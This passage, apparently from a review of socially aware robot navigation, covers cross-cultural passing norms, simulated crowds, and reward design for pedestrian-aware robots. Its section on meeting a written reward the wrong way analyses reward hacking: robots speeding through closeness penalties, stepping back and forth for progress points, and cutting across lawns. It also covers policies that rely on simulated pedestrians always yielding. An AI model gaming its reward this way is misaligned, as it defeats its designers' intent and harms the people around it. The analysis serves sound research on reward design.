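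Knowing the country would remove most of the disagreement in the combined file, though it wouldn't remove disagreement that comes from personal style, like that among SCAND's demonstrators. But the side people use can't be inferred from the corridor itself. *Collective Information Processing and Pattern Formation in swarms, flocks and crowds* (2010) attributes the choice of side to chance and learning. At first people dodge either way, but someone who has dodged successfully tends to go the same way next time, so a small accidental majority grows into a large one. Two towns with identical corridors can therefore end up using opposite sides.

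### A new corridor or a new country

Suppose a robot learns to keep right at a university in Pittsburgh and then starts work at a railway station in the same city, where the passages are narrower and the crowds denser than in its recordings. The robot may navigate badly, but the rule it learned still holds, so recordings of crowds or a better network should help.

Now suppose the owner moves the robot to Singapore, to a corridor of the usual size with the usual number of people in it. People there tend to keep left. A better network would make things worse, because the robot would keep right more reliably. A program that checks for unfamiliar scenes would probably flag the station, but nothing the sensors detect in this corridor would trigger a flag. Vulcan would have had the same problem, because it ignored the particular building so that it could use its counts anywhere.

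Norms about giving way and distance vary too. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of region-specific driving knowledge, describes a pedestrian waiting at a zebra crossing without a traffic light. In Britain, people expect drivers to slow down early and stop before the pedestrian steps out. American drivers also have to yield, but their behavior varies between cities. Indian law also gives the pedestrian priority, but compliance is weak, so a car that learned by watching Indian drivers would often learn to break the law. *Bi-cultural Investigation of Collisions in Social Navigation* describes a hypothetical American service robot in Israel, where strangers come closer than it expects and sometimes touch lightly in passing. The robot might struggle to find a way through, and an Israeli robot might seem too aggressive in the United States.

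### Recordings from five countries

Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, tried to capture this kind of variation in one dataset, released as a preprint in July 2026. Eight teams in five countries collected 29.35 hours of data from robots and 43.5 hours of pedestrian tracking from overhead cameras:

| Site | Country | Robot | Robot data | Overhead data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National University of Singapore | Singapore | Robot dog | 6.54 h | 10.01 h |
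| Miraikan science museum | Japan | Suitcase robot | 7.53 h | 12.39 h |
| Keio University | Japan | Suitcase robot | 1.35 h | 3.84 h |
| Carnegie Mellon University | United States | Suitcase robot | 1.56 h | 2.65 h |
| University of Michigan | United States | Slim mobile robot with an arm | 3.20 h | 5.10 h |
| George Mason University | United States | Four-wheeled rover | 3.45 h | 2.30 h |
| University of Extremadura | Spain | Tall service robot | 3.29 h | none |
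| University of Bonn | Germany | Robot dog, older model | 2.43 h | 7.27 h |

The paper counts seven robot embodiments, although three sites used the same suitcase design. Each operator chose a destination before setting off. Remote operators stayed as far away as they safely could so that passers-by would think the robot was driving itself, but operators of the suitcase robots walked along holding the handle. Software tracked the pedestrians in the overhead video, and people then checked and corrected about 72,000 paths.

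Marpally and colleagues present it as common knowledge that people prefer to walk on the right in the United States, Spain and Germany and on the left in Singapore, Japan and India. They could check this in only four of these countries, because no team recorded in India and the Spanish site had no overhead camera. For every pair of moving pedestrians who came within four meters of each other, they noted where each person was at the closest point. People in Germany and the United States overwhelmingly passed on the right. People in Singapore and at the Japanese museum tended to pass on the left, but less clearly, and least clearly in narrow corridors.

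Training on ACME without noting the country would reproduce the invented example. According to the paper's list, the robots spent 13.9 hours in countries where people keep right and 15.4 hours in countries where they keep left. The tracked pedestrians are much less evenly split, with about four in five recorded in Japan or Singapore.

Marpally and colleagues observe that the passing side tends to match the driving side, which a robot could look up anywhere in the world. But *Collective Information Processing* reports that lanes of pedestrians form mostly on the right in London, where cars keep left, and says that Koreans reportedly walk on the left, although they drive on the right. Thomas, Churches and colleagues (2017), in *An investigation of left/right driving rules on deviations while walking*, had 36 Australians and 34 Swiss walk through the middle of a doorway. The Swiss drifted to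 the right and the Australians did not, which the researchers attribute to a small effect of driving habits on top of a general tendency to drift right. *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (2009) suggests a better test, looking for a preferred side in crowded places without cars.

### How models trained elsewhere did

Marpally and colleagues tested two navigation networks, ViNT and NoMaD, which steer from camera images and are meant to work in new places with little further training. The training data for both included SCAND. The table shows the average distance between the end of each network's predicted path and the end of the demonstrator's path. MuSoHu is a dataset recorded by people wearing sensors as they walked.

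| | SCAND | MuSoHu | ACME |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViNT | 0.46 m | 0.83 m | 0.85 m |
| NoMaD | 0.79 m | 1.53 m | 1.44 m |

Five programs that predict where pedestrians will go did worse on ACME than on ETH and UCY, the two small and mostly outdoor collections they were trained on. Each program was given 3.2 seconds of walking, made 20 predictions for the next 4.8 seconds, and was scored on the best one. The most recent program, MoFlow, was off by an average of 0.21 m on ETH and UCY and 0.31 m on ACME. For ACME pedestrians who were moving, it was off by 0.54 m.

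The paper presents these results as evidence that models trained on narrow data don't generalize across cultures and places. They are good evidence that the models do worse outside their training data, but little evidence about culture. ViNT and NoMaD did almost as badly on MuSoHu as on ACME, and the sites also differ in crowding, weather and purpose. Museum visitors, for example, walk slowly and stop to look at things. A standard planner failed about twice as often per minute on ACME as on SCAND, but mostly because someone was standing where it was headed.

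One way to test the effect of culture would be to train a model in one country and compare its errors there with its errors in another. An easier test would be to flip the Japanese and Singaporean paths from left to right. Japanese pedestrians also tend to overtake on the right, according to *A Microscopic “Social Norm” Model*, so the flipped paths should look fairly familiar to a model trained on people who keep right. If the model made smaller errors on the flipped paths than on the originals, the difference in convention would have caused part of its original error.

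Seven of the eight sites are university campuses, and the eighth is the museum. Two campuses on different continents may have more in common than a campus and a rush-hour station in the same city, so ACME could easily understate how much norms vary. The robot type also mostly changes with the site. Only the suitcase robot appears in both Japan and the United States, and Marpally and colleagues note that passers-by responded mainly to the person holding it.

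*Bi3* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a more controlled dataset with the same problem. In Michigan and Toulouse, 74 people carried blocks across a space 3.5 meters square while a robot drove among them. The robot weighed 24.5 kg in Michigan and 226.8 kg in Toulouse. If people in Toulouse gave it more room, the reason might be the country or the robot's weight. Using both robots at both sites would separate the two explanations.

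### The emergency drug and the queue

The right behavior can change within one building. A hospital robot carrying an emergency drug can be less polite than one carrying mail. A planner can represent this difference by changing how heavily it weighs delay against politeness.

Suppose two people are walking slowly down a hospital corridor, and a robot behind them can either follow for ten seconds or squeeze past. If the penalty is 20 points for the discomfort of squeezing past and 1 point for each second of delay, a robot delivering mail should follow. If the robot is carrying a drug that a patient needs, and the penalty for delay is 50 points a second, it should squeeze past. The corridor, the people and the robot are the same in both cases, so a learner trained on unlabeled recordings of both kinds of trip might treat the two choices as interchangeable. A corridor camera can't show what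 the robot is carrying, so the hospital has to give the learner that information.

Weights let the robot trade safety against delay, though. If a collision has a penalty of 1,000 points, a 20-second delay in an emergency counts as much as knocking somebody over, so it seems better to make safety a fixed requirement. A weight also can't tell the robot whether the local convention is left or right, only how much to count it.

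People also need to see why a robot is pushing ahead. NAVER LABS Europe's *Socially Aware Robot Navigation* describes a test in which a robot claimed priority at an elevator by moving slowly forward with an alert sound and a light. Most participants understood the signal, but they found it aggressive and thought only an urgent case would justify it. A hospital robot that hurries without any sign of an emergency would probably seem rude.

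Queuing norms govern the order in which people get served and apply even when nobody is moving, so a robot can't follow them just by predicting people's movements. *Learning Social Cost Functions for Human-Aware Path Planning* (Eirale, Leonetti and Chiaberge, 2024) added a map of places to avoid to an ordinary route planner. A neural network draws this map, which covers a 24-by-24-meter area, from the positions of nearby people and the robot's goal. Around a queue, it draws a U-shaped wall that is open behind the last person, so the shortest remaining route to the counter goes through the back of the line. When people are in conversation, it marks the gaps between them as places to avoid.

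The network learned this from 500,000 artificial examples. A program made each one by placing the wall first and then the people inside it. The researchers therefore wrote the norm themselves, and the network learned only to recognize where it applies. It did so in 95.75% of 400 test queues, some with as many as 15 people, though it had trained on queues of at most five. It often failed when people stood more than a meter out of line, so it would have trouble with a curved queue, and it began to fail when they stood about three meters apart.

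In the training examples, every queue led to the robot's own goal. The network therefore learned how to join a line, but not what to do when a line is merely in its way, which was the problem at the airport café. It also represents a person's turn by their position on the floor, so it has no line to detect in a waiting room where people sit anywhere and remember who arrived before them.

### Norms for people and norms for robots

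People may not want a robot to follow the same rules as human pedestrians. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022) gives the robot a more deferential role than people expect of another pedestrian. In most of its test scenarios, the robot should yield and make room, ideally so smoothly that the person hardly notices it.

It makes some sense for robots to give way to people, because waiting doesn't bother a robot, although it may bother its owner. But a robot that always gives way may never get into a busy elevator. NAVER LABS Europe studied this problem for delivery robots in an office building in Korea. Gallo, Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring machine-like behaviors for socially acceptable robot navigation in elevators*, watched how people share elevators and concluded that fully copying them has limits. They proposed that robots should be "machine-like",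 doing their job without disrupting people's routines. Gallo, Bioche and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the integration of human-like and machine-like robot behaviors*, then had people share an elevator with a robot controlled by a hidden operator.

NAVER LABS Europe reports that people did not always expect the robots to follow human conventions, especially about who goes first. They liked a robot that waited in a fixed spot, because it was visible and predictable, but they also wanted it to adapt when circumstances changed. They read meaning into everything it did, so when a robot that had taken priority paused for safety, some took the pause as a change of mind and went ahead.

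A robot's form also affects how people treat it. *PeRoI* (2025) recorded pedestrians near three stationary robots, of which a robot dog attracted people most. In ACME, the operators in Singapore played the phrase "Attention, Robot Here" in a wider range of conditions than those in Spain. Marpally and colleagues think this is because the robot dog in Singapore was at most 40 centimeters tall, while the robot in Spain was 1.33 meters tall and easier to see.

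Even the passing side may matter less for robots. *Evaluating the comfort of robot paths in varying-width corridors* cites an earlier finding that the side on which a country drives did not significantly affect how observers rated robots following a corridor wall. Its own participants rarely mentioned sides, but they were all Japanese and the researchers did not mirror the corridors, so the study can't show whether the side matters. The people Goyal and colleagues quoted after the hallway experiment didn't complain about sides either.

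If the norms for robots differ from those for people, recordings of people walking are the wrong evidence for the robot norms. Recordings of people steering robots are better evidence, but they reflect the operator's idea of how a robot should behave. In many places, robots are also too new for any norm about them to exist. One could develop through repeated encounters, as the convention about which side of a corridor to walk on probably did. But a company can change the behavior of its whole fleet overnight, so it could largely choose the convention itself.

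### Learning the context or setting it

One way to handle this variation is to collect more varied recordings, label them with their context, and let a network learn which conventions depend on which parts of it. Ten countries, ACME's 12 types of scene, five kinds of robot and three tasks make 1,800 combinations, and ACME's 29.35 hours, split evenly, would give each about one minute. The network doesn't need data from every combination if, for example, the passing side depends only on the country, but someone has to assume this or collect enough data to check it.

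Such a network could adapt quickly to a new place. Suppose it has learned that 85% of people keep right in some countries and 15% do in others, and at first it considers both kinds equally likely. Each person it sees keeping left is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, times as likely in a left-keeping country. After two such people, the odds that it is in a left-keeping country are 32 to 1, or 97%. The robot should count only people passing one another, because the pedestrians who met Vulcan moved over partly to make room for it. A robot trained on the combined file couldn't adapt this way, because it never learned that there were two kinds of country.

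The alternative is to let whoever deploys the robot set its conduct, as *SoGuDiff* (September 2026) does. The program has four settings, each from −1 to +1: how much distance to keep, which side to pass on, how readily to yield, and how far to avoid splitting groups. Like other diffusion policies, it refines a random path in steps. At each step its network estimates the correction from the scene alone, and then again from the scene plus each setting in use. The program adds the weighted differences:

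correction = scene estimate + Σ wᵢ (estimate with setting *i* − scene estimate).

Because the settings enter separately, the deployer can change or combine them without retraining. In 500 simulated scenes per setting, the average distance to the nearest pedestrian rose from 2.27 m to 3.28 m between the two ends of the distance scale. The share of time the robot spent between two people walking together fell from 20% to 7.5% as it deferred more to groups. The passing side is scored from −1 (always left) to +1 (always right), and these are the results:

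| Settings | Passing score | Passes on the requested side, if each counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.76 | 88% |
| Left | −0.71 | 85% |
| Right, with the other three also at +1 | +0.41 | 70% |
| Left, with most distance and least yielding | −0.25 | 62% |

Settings used alone worked about as well as a human convention does, but they had a weaker effect in combination. The program divides a fixed total weight among the settings in use, so each gets less, and the settings can also conflict. The test was limited because the simulated pedestrians ignored the robot. *SoGuDiff* also ran on a real robot, but the paper includes no ratings from people nearby.

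The settings solve the problem of the combined file, because the deployer supplies the missing context. They would also suit a hospital, where staff know when a delivery is urgent. But they cover only conduct that the designers thought of, which doesn't include joining a queue. The deployer also has to know the local norm, and someone who set the passing side from the driving side might get London wrong. The robot has to be able to follow the norm while moving, too, and a distance that suits a quiet hall can make it freeze in a dense crowd. The paper suggests that a later version could choose its own settings from what it perceives, but that would again require recordings that show which settings suit which places.

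### Who decides what is appropriate

When a deployer sets how a robot behaves, the people who meet the robot have no say. *SoGuDiff* relaxes social conventions in favor of efficiency at the lower end of three of its scales, and a company paid per delivery has a reason to choose that end.

*What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025) reports an online survey about a self-driving cart. People who imagined riding in the cart felt much safer when it passed a pedestrian on the right than when it waited for the path to clear, but there was no significant difference for people who imagined being the pedestrian. Those imagining the pedestrian's role did prefer the cart to drive on the left in a corridor where everyone walked the same way.

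A company that tracks only its robots' travel times might also not notice the harm. *PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulated three ways of steering a robot among pedestrians modeled on 202 invented people, then compared them again after giving the same people a deadline. The deadline reversed 8.6% of the comparisons based on the robot's travel time, but 22.4% of those based on how long the robot delayed pedestrians. A robot that pulled aside early to be considerate delayed people more when they were hurried, while the other two ways of steering delayed them less. The simulation illustrates the risk, but its percentages are weak evidence about real pedestrians because a language model supplied the people's reactions.

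When a robot learns from recordings, somebody still chooses where to record and whom to leave out. A robot that follows the local majority may also serve some people badly. Francis and colleagues list people's differing abilities as part of the context, and a person on crutches may need more room than most people in the recordings.

Different groups should probably decide different conventions. Local walkers can settle which side to pass on by how they walk, since hardly anyone loses by it. A hospital is in the best position to say what counts as an emergency. Distance and yielding are harder to settle, because rules that save the operator time may make pedestrians less comfortable. A city could set minimum standards for these and let operators decide whether to exceed them. To choose the standards, it would have to ask residents, including those who avoid the busiest pavements and so seldom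 appear in recordings.

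## What a robot learns from simulated pedestrians

Simulated pedestrians can react to a robot, unlike recorded ones, and collisions with them injure nobody. Learning by trial and error also takes many encounters, which a simulator can run quickly. In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) put simulated walkers through 3,000 rounds of practice in about nine hours. Mavrogiannis and colleagues add that studies with real people are expensive, hard to design well and subject to ethics review.

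*Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) lists 65 systems built with reinforcement learning, 40 of which were tested only in simulation. Anything those 40 systems learned about people came from the behavior that programmers gave the simulated pedestrians.

### How to program a crowd

Most simulated crowds use one of two models. The social force model treats walkers as particles that are pulled toward their goals and pushed away by walls and other people. ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance) gives each walker the positions and speeds of its neighbors. The walker then picks a velocity that avoids a collision if the neighbor does half of the avoiding.

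Mavrogiannis and colleagues found in 2021 that most recent papers used pedestrians simulated with ORCA for both training and testing. According to Kabir and Mysorewala, the most popular simulator, CrowdNav, still uses ORCA or social forces. Newer simulators can use recorded human motion, but researchers have been slow to adopt them.

Mavrogiannis and colleagues, drawing on work by Fraichard and Levesy, list three unrealistic assumptions in these simulators. Every walker obeys the same law, every walker knows the state of all its neighbors, and walkers may collide as long as the result looks right on screen.

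A policy can come to rely on any of these simplifications. If a robot and a pedestrian approach a blind corner from opposite sides at 1.2 m/s each, the gap between them closes at 2.4 m/s. A simulated walker that detects the robot around the corner from five meters away has about two seconds to adjust, while a real person who first sees it at two meters has about 0.8 seconds. Training only with the simulated walker gives the robot no incentive to slow down at corners. If all the simulated walkers also follow the same law of motion, the robot has no incentive to distinguish a commuter running for a train from a tourist looking at a map.

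### When everyone gives way

Suppose a robot and a pedestrian are heading for the same gap. If the robot presses on and the pedestrian yields, the robot saves 2 points' worth of time. If the pedestrian doesn't yield, the robot loses 50 points. Waiting scores 0. When a share *p* of pedestrians yield, pressing on earns on average

2*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 52*p* − 50,

which is positive only if *p* is above 50/52, or about 96%.

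| Share of pedestrians who yield | Average score for pressing on |
|---|---|
| 100% | +2 |
| 99% | +1.48 |
| 96% | −0.08 |
| 90% | −3.2 |

In a simulator where every pedestrian yields, pressing on is always the best choice, so the robot is right to learn it. More practice only strengthens the habit. Raising the penalty from 50 to 5,000 wouldn't help, because the robot never incurs it. But on a pavement where 90% of people yield, the same habit loses 3.2 points per encounter on average.

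The opposite assumption also causes problems. A robot trained in a simulator where nobody yields would always wait, even where 99% of people would have made room. In a dense crowd it might never move. Mavrogiannis and colleagues note that a robot that doesn't expect cooperation can wrongly conclude that no safe path exists. A robot has to rely on other people to some extent, so training in the simulator has to produce the right amount of reliance.

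The robot would do better still if it could tell who will yield. Suppose the 10% who don't yield are all looking at their phones. A robot that keeps going unless it sees a phone earns 1.8 points per encounter, versus 0 for always waiting. It can learn this only if the simulator includes phone users and the robot can perceive what they are doing. Mavrogiannis and colleagues suggest making some simulated walkers inattentive, but not completely, because a robot at the edge of someone's vision may still get their attention. They also suggest varying how far walkers will depart from their intended path.

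### Crossing a circle with no sensors

Mavrogiannis and colleagues also tested how much a cooperative crowd can hide a robot's poor navigation. Up to 49 simulated people and a robot crossed a circular area, each heading for the opposite point. In one version, the robot had no sensor data. In another, it went straight for its goal and stopped whenever it came within 20 centimeters of somebody.

In a crowd of ORCA walkers, two crude robots, one that stopped and one without sensors, arrived sooner on average than a robot that ran ORCA. In a crowd that followed the social force model, the stopping robot failed to reach its goal once there were more than 0.2 people per square meter, and the robot without sensors collided in more than 70% of trials. Arriving quickly among ORCA walkers is therefore weak evidence that a robot can deal with people, since a robot that couldn't see them also arrived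 quickly.

Mavrogiannis and colleagues trained several learning programs in a crowd of ORCA walkers and in a social force crowd. The programs trained among ORCA walkers were more conservative, though one might expect them to be pushy. Those trained in the social force crowd moved faster and had more collisions, but they also coped better when tested in the crowd they hadn't trained in.

This doesn't refute the yielding example, because the comparison changed both the crowd and the demonstrator. Each program first imitated a demonstrator, an ORCA walker in one case and a social force walker in the other, and then practiced by trial and error. The caution may have come from the demonstrator rather than the crowd. The experiment also didn't measure how often a robot pressed on expecting someone to give way. It shows that the choice of simulated people strongly affects what a robot learns, but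 not whether learned policies exploit those people's tendency to yield.

### A passing side that nobody wrote down

Chen and colleagues' work is now mainly of historical interest in robotics, but it clearly shows simulated walkers developing something like a convention. It started from an earlier program, CADRL (collision avoidance with deep reinforcement learning). Each simulated walker could see the other's position, velocity and size, but not its goal or preferred speed. The reward depended only on reaching the goal quickly and not colliding with or coming too close to the other walker. All walkers used the same policy.

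When two identical walkers had to swap places, they passed each other on the right. They still did so when their starting positions were slightly out of line, but with a larger offset they passed on the left, because that path was shorter. Two walkers of different sizes and speeds also tended to pass on the left. Chen and colleagues explain that the network took in position, velocity, size and goal together, so there was no reason for its tie-breaking to depend on position alone. The side also depended on the network's starting values and on the random encounters in its training.

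A new version, SA-CADRL (SA stands for "socially aware"), could train with four walkers at once. Its reward added a fixed penalty whenever the nearest walker was in one of three zones around the robot. For the right-hand rule, the robot was penalized if an oncoming walker was one to four meters ahead and up to two meters to its right. It was also penalized if it was overtaking somebody slightly to its left, since that would mean passing on the right. A similar zone covered crossing paths. Reversing the zones produced the left-hand rule.

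Chen and colleagues argue that defining violations is easier than describing good walking, because people can say what counts as a violation even if they can't say exactly how to turn aside. The zones used to define violations didn't have to be precise. Training took about 700 rounds with the original zones and 1,250 with zones 30% smaller, but the resulting behavior was much the same. Zones that were too large could keep training from converging.

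Even with the penalty, some policies still used the wrong side after 2,000 rounds, because walkers who vary their steps at random rarely find a complete path around the other side. Chen and colleagues solved this by sometimes replacing the practice paths with their mirror images.

They tested the programs on 200 random encounters, balanced between left and right. The extra time in this table is the time beyond what a straight walk at the preferred speed would take, and the other columns show how far each program favored the right-hand rule when two walkers met:

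| | Passing on the right | Crossing | Overtaking on the left | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 55% | 49% | 50% | 0.46 s |
| CADRL | 63% | 62% | 57% | 0.25 s |
| SA-CADRL, no side penalty | 90% | 68% | 37% | 0.27 s |
| SA-CADRL, right-hand penalty | 98% | 85% | 83% | 0.31 s |
| SA-CADRL, left-hand penalty | 2% | 15% | 14% | 0.30 s |

Without the penalty, SA-CADRL usually passed and overtook on the right, which matches neither human rule. With it, the walkers followed whichever rule the programmers chose. Chen and colleagues reported that this increased extra travel time by about 20%, or a few hundredths of a second per trip. The walkers followed the rule less consistently in groups of four, where the right-hand version passed on the right 88% of the time and overtook on the left 70%.

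Chen and colleagues also tested the right-hand version on a real vehicle in a busy university building. It drove to ten goals, on average more than 50 meters apart, at walking speed, while about ten people a minute came within two meters. The safety driver never had to intervene. That is encouraging for a policy trained entirely in simulation, but ten trips of 50 meters take only about seven minutes, in which the vehicle would meet about 70 people. If it caused trouble with one person in a hundred, it would still pass 70 people without incident about half the time. The researchers didn't count how often it kept to the norm or ask the people it passed about its behavior.

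### Do norms come from efficient avoidance?

Chen and colleagues conjecture that social norms emerge when people avoid each other efficiently and expect others to do the same, rather than being precise rules of procedure. In their simulations, a shared passing side can appear without anyone writing it into the reward. The conjecture also fits the fact that either side would work if everyone used the same one.

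The evidence for this conjecture is weaker than it looks. ORCA walkers also avoid each other reciprocally, but they showed almost no preference for a side, so reciprocity alone doesn't produce a convention. The agents that did develop one were all copies of the same network, so a slight bias to the right in that network would make them all favor the right without any negotiation. Pedestrians have separate brains, so a town has to settle on a side over many encounters. An experiment with separate learners, each with its own network, would test the conjecture much better.

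The convention that emerged also differed from human ones because it depended on the size and speed of the oncoming pedestrian. People who keep right do so even when the person coming toward them is large or slow. A rule that varies with size and speed is hard for strangers to predict, and passing conventions exist mainly to make people's movements predictable.

Efficient avoidance also can't account for norms that require people to give something up, such as waiting in a queue. Walking to the front is quick and need not involve touching anybody, so an agent that optimized only for speed and avoiding collisions would do it. The conjecture plausibly explains why people settle on a convention such as passing on one side, but it doesn't explain which side they choose. Chen and colleagues had to add a penalty to get the passing side that people use.

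### Meeting a written reward the wrong way

When engineers write social behavior into the reward, they risk reward hacking. The robot that sped up to collect its final reward sooner was a mild case. Language models also hack their rewards, but in navigation the calculation is easy to follow.

Kabir and Mysorewala report that every system they surveyed rewards the robot for arriving and penalizes it for colliding and for coming uncomfortably close to people. Suppose the penalty for closeness is 1 point for each second within a meter of somebody, and a robot passes half a meter from a standing person. About 1.7 meters of its path lie inside that one-meter zone. At 0.6 m/s it loses 2.9 points, and at 1.2 m/s it loses 1.4, so it can halve the penalty by speeding up where the person would most like it to slow down.

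Many systems also reward progress toward the goal. If a robot earns 1 point for each meter it gets closer and loses nothing for moving away, it can step back and forth over the same meter ten times and collect 10 points. Subtracting a point for each meter it moves away removes the loophole, because every round trip then adds up to zero.

The penalty in SA-CADRL also had gaps. The zone for oncoming walkers applied only if the agent and the walker were heading in nearly opposite directions, so an agent could in principle have escaped the penalty by veering off at a sharp angle and still passing on the wrong side. But this takes longer than keeping right, and Chen and colleagues report that the trained agents kept to the intended side in all their validation cases. A written penalty is fairly safe when the intended behavior is also the easiest way to avoid it. This is true of passing on the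 correct side, but often not of norms that take more effort to follow, such as going around the end of a long queue.

### A compliance reward for pavements

Recent systems learn far more from demonstrations before they practice on a written reward. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SocialNav*, trained a large model that takes in camera images and produces a short path. It first imitated 2 million paths extracted from internet videos of people walking and 1.7 million paths from simulated scenes, and then 340,000 paths from real robots, including those in SCAND. It also studied 1.2 million images in which annotators had marked where people may walk. Only after this did Guo and colleagues refine it by reinforcement learning in a virtual city. Their reward has four parts:

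reward = compliance + similarity to an expert + smoothness + progress,

with weights on the last three.

The compliance part uses a map of where walking is acceptable, which excludes lawns, flower beds and traffic lanes. For each point on the robot's path, the program measures the distance to the nearest forbidden ground, and then takes the average, *d*. If the expert's average is *d*\*, the score is

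2 / (1 + exp(−(*d* − *d*\*)/0.5)).

A robot with the same clearance as the expert scores 1. With a meter more it scores 1.76, and with a meter less it scores 0.24.

This formula does not account for yielding or for the side on which the robot passes people. On a straight pavement four meters wide, the point farthest from forbidden ground is the middle. The expert paths also follow the middle, because they are shortest routes along center lines that annotators drew on the map. If a robot moved one meter to the right, as a considerate person might, its compliance score would fall from 1 to 0.24 and its similarity score from 1 to 0.56.

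Training on this reward teaches the robot to stay on the pavement, although Guo and colleagues write that it learns the principles behind social conventions. They acknowledge in their conclusion that the reward relies on handwritten rules and that the method should go beyond walkable ground to conventions that depend on context.

The test has similar limits. It covers 180 trips in nine scenes that the model had not seen. The compliance score is the share of the distance that the robot traveled on acceptable ground, or zero if the trip failed. A trip succeeds if the robot ends within three meters of its goal after fewer than three collisions, so a robot that bumped into two people but never left the pavement could score 100%. Unlike an ORCA crowd, the simulated pedestrians follow their own routes and don't cooperate with the robot. The robot can't succeed by relying on them to make way, but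 the test also doesn't measure whether it can negotiate with people who do respond.

Within these limits, one comparison is a good measurement of what a missing reward term does:

| | Trips completed | Compliance score | Compliance on completed trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.4% | 78.2% | 93% |
| Reinforcement learning without the compliance part | 84.7% | 61.4% | 72% |
| Reinforcement learning with the full reward | 86.1% | 82.5% | 96% |

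The last column is the compliance score divided by the share of trips completed. Practicing with a reward that left out compliance made the robot considerably less compliant than imitation alone did, although it completed as many trips. Guo and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts, which the progress part of the reward favors. Progress is the straight-line distance between the start and end of the robot's path, compared with the same distance for the expert's path. An expert who walks three meters along a lawn, turns the corner and walks four more ends up five meters from the start. A robot that walks seven meters straight across the grass ends up seven meters away and scores higher.

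With the compliance part of the reward restored, reinforcement learning improved on imitation by about four points. Most of the robot's good behavior therefore came from the demonstrations and the marked images, and the written reward mainly kept reinforcement learning from undoing it. On a real robot dog, SocialNav completed 51 of 60 trips at a street crossing, in an office park and in a shopping mall, compared with 37 for the best competing system. Guo and colleagues did not report ratings from people nearby.

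### Staying close to the experts

*ABot-N0* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four-part reward in a larger model from the same company. That model also follows spoken-style instructions, looks for objects and accompanies people. The paper keeps the similarity part of the reward "to prevent reward hacking". The reasoning is that a robot exploiting a loophole will usually do something no expert would do, such as rushing past a person or stepping back and forth, and will lose similarity points.

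The protection depends on the formula for the similarity score. In SocialNav, the main term is exp(−*D*), where *D* is the average distance in meters between the robot's path and the expert's. The term equals 1 for a perfect match, 0.61 at half a meter, 0.37 at one meter and 0.05 at three. Small departures therefore lower the score sharply, but a robot that is already three meters off loses almost nothing more by going farther. If Chu and colleagues kept this formula, a loophole worth enough points could still lead the robot far from the expert's path.

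Neither team reports a run without the similarity part, so their results don't show how much hacking it prevents. SocialNav's comparison does show that it isn't sufficient, because the robot trained with the similarity part but without the compliance part still took the shortcuts. ABot-N0 has a slightly higher compliance score than SocialNav, 85.1% against 82.5%, but it also uses a different model and much more training data, so the reward may have nothing to do with the difference.

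The compliance score omits collisions, a weakness in some of ABot-N0's results on following a person. In the simplest test, ABot-N0 kept the person in view 87.6% of the time, compared with 81.0% for the best earlier system, but its collision rate was 8.5%, compared with 2.1%. It also collided more often when similar-looking people were around, but less often when the person was frequently hidden from view.

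The similarity part can't make the robot more considerate than the expert. If the expert is a route planner that follows the middle of the path, staying close to its route keeps the robot off the grass but gives it no reason to move over for anyone.

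## Written descriptions of norms as a second source

People seldom explain the rules of walking while they walk, but they do write about them. Etiquette columns tell readers not to step between a photographer and the person posing, safety manuals tell them to keep clear of ladders, and travelers complain online about strangers who push into queues. Developers have trained large models on much of this writing, so roboticists have begun asking those models what a considerate walker would do.

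Written descriptions help most where footage is least informative. A camera seldom records anyone breaking a strong prohibition, but a single sentence can state it. Written descriptions also give the reasons for norms. If every walker in a recording swings wide around a worker on a ladder, they may be leaving room for a bulky object, or they may fear that the worker will fall. Both explanations fit the same paths, but they imply different distances from a parked cart of the same size. A leaflet on ladder safety would show which one is right.

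Writing might supply the assumptions about human error that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing from behavior. Someone who apologizes online for cutting into a queue they hadn't noticed is reporting both a preference and a mistake. The theorem still applies to writing, because writing is also behavior, and under a perverse enough theory every apology is a lie. But the modest assumption that people roughly mean what they write is enough to rule out the mirror-image reward.

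The idea predates today's models. In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues taught programs to tell proper from improper behavior using an American children's comic strip in which one boy always behaves well and another always behaves badly.

### What the models have picked up

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. One part of it converts images into the same kind of numerical code that the rest of the network uses for words. Developers train it largely on web data, mostly by having it predict the next piece of text, and then adjust it to follow instructions. Nobody has to label the norms, because predicting what people write requires learning them.

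Learning from written descriptions works very well for everyday norms in the United States. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compared models' predictions with Americans' collective judgment of ordinary behavior in various settings. GPT-4.5's predictions accounted for 89% of the variation in those judgments and GPT-5's for 91%, better than nearly all individual people. Unlike Vulcan's tally, this evidence concerns what people think is appropriate and not only what they do. The models' errors were systematic, though, so asking the same question many times would not average them out.

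Judging a scene is harder than judging a description. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,853 multiple-choice questions about short videos filmed from a participant's point of view. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and helping conflicts with staying on firm ground. The model picks the most appropriate of five actions and then the best justification. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Always choosing the same option would score about 25%.

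Rezaei and colleagues read the models' reasoning on 100 of the questions and traced most errors to poor judgment of norms, not to misreading the video. Showing GPT-4o five similar solved examples raised its score from 39.8% to 49.2%, while five random ones raised it only to 41.3%, so relevant guidance helped. The gap between models and people is partly due to the study's design, because two people checked every question and the researchers settled disagreements, which left questions that people tend to agree on. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

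All the annotators were American, so a high score would show only that a model knows American norms. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tests models on norms from 16 countries, using pairs of images that differ in one meaningful detail. In one pair, a guest in Japan gives a plate decorated with either three fish or four, and four is offensive because the Japanese word for four sounds like the word for death. The model labels each image as appropriate, offensive or neutral, and scores only if both labels are right. Random guessing would succeed 11% of the time.

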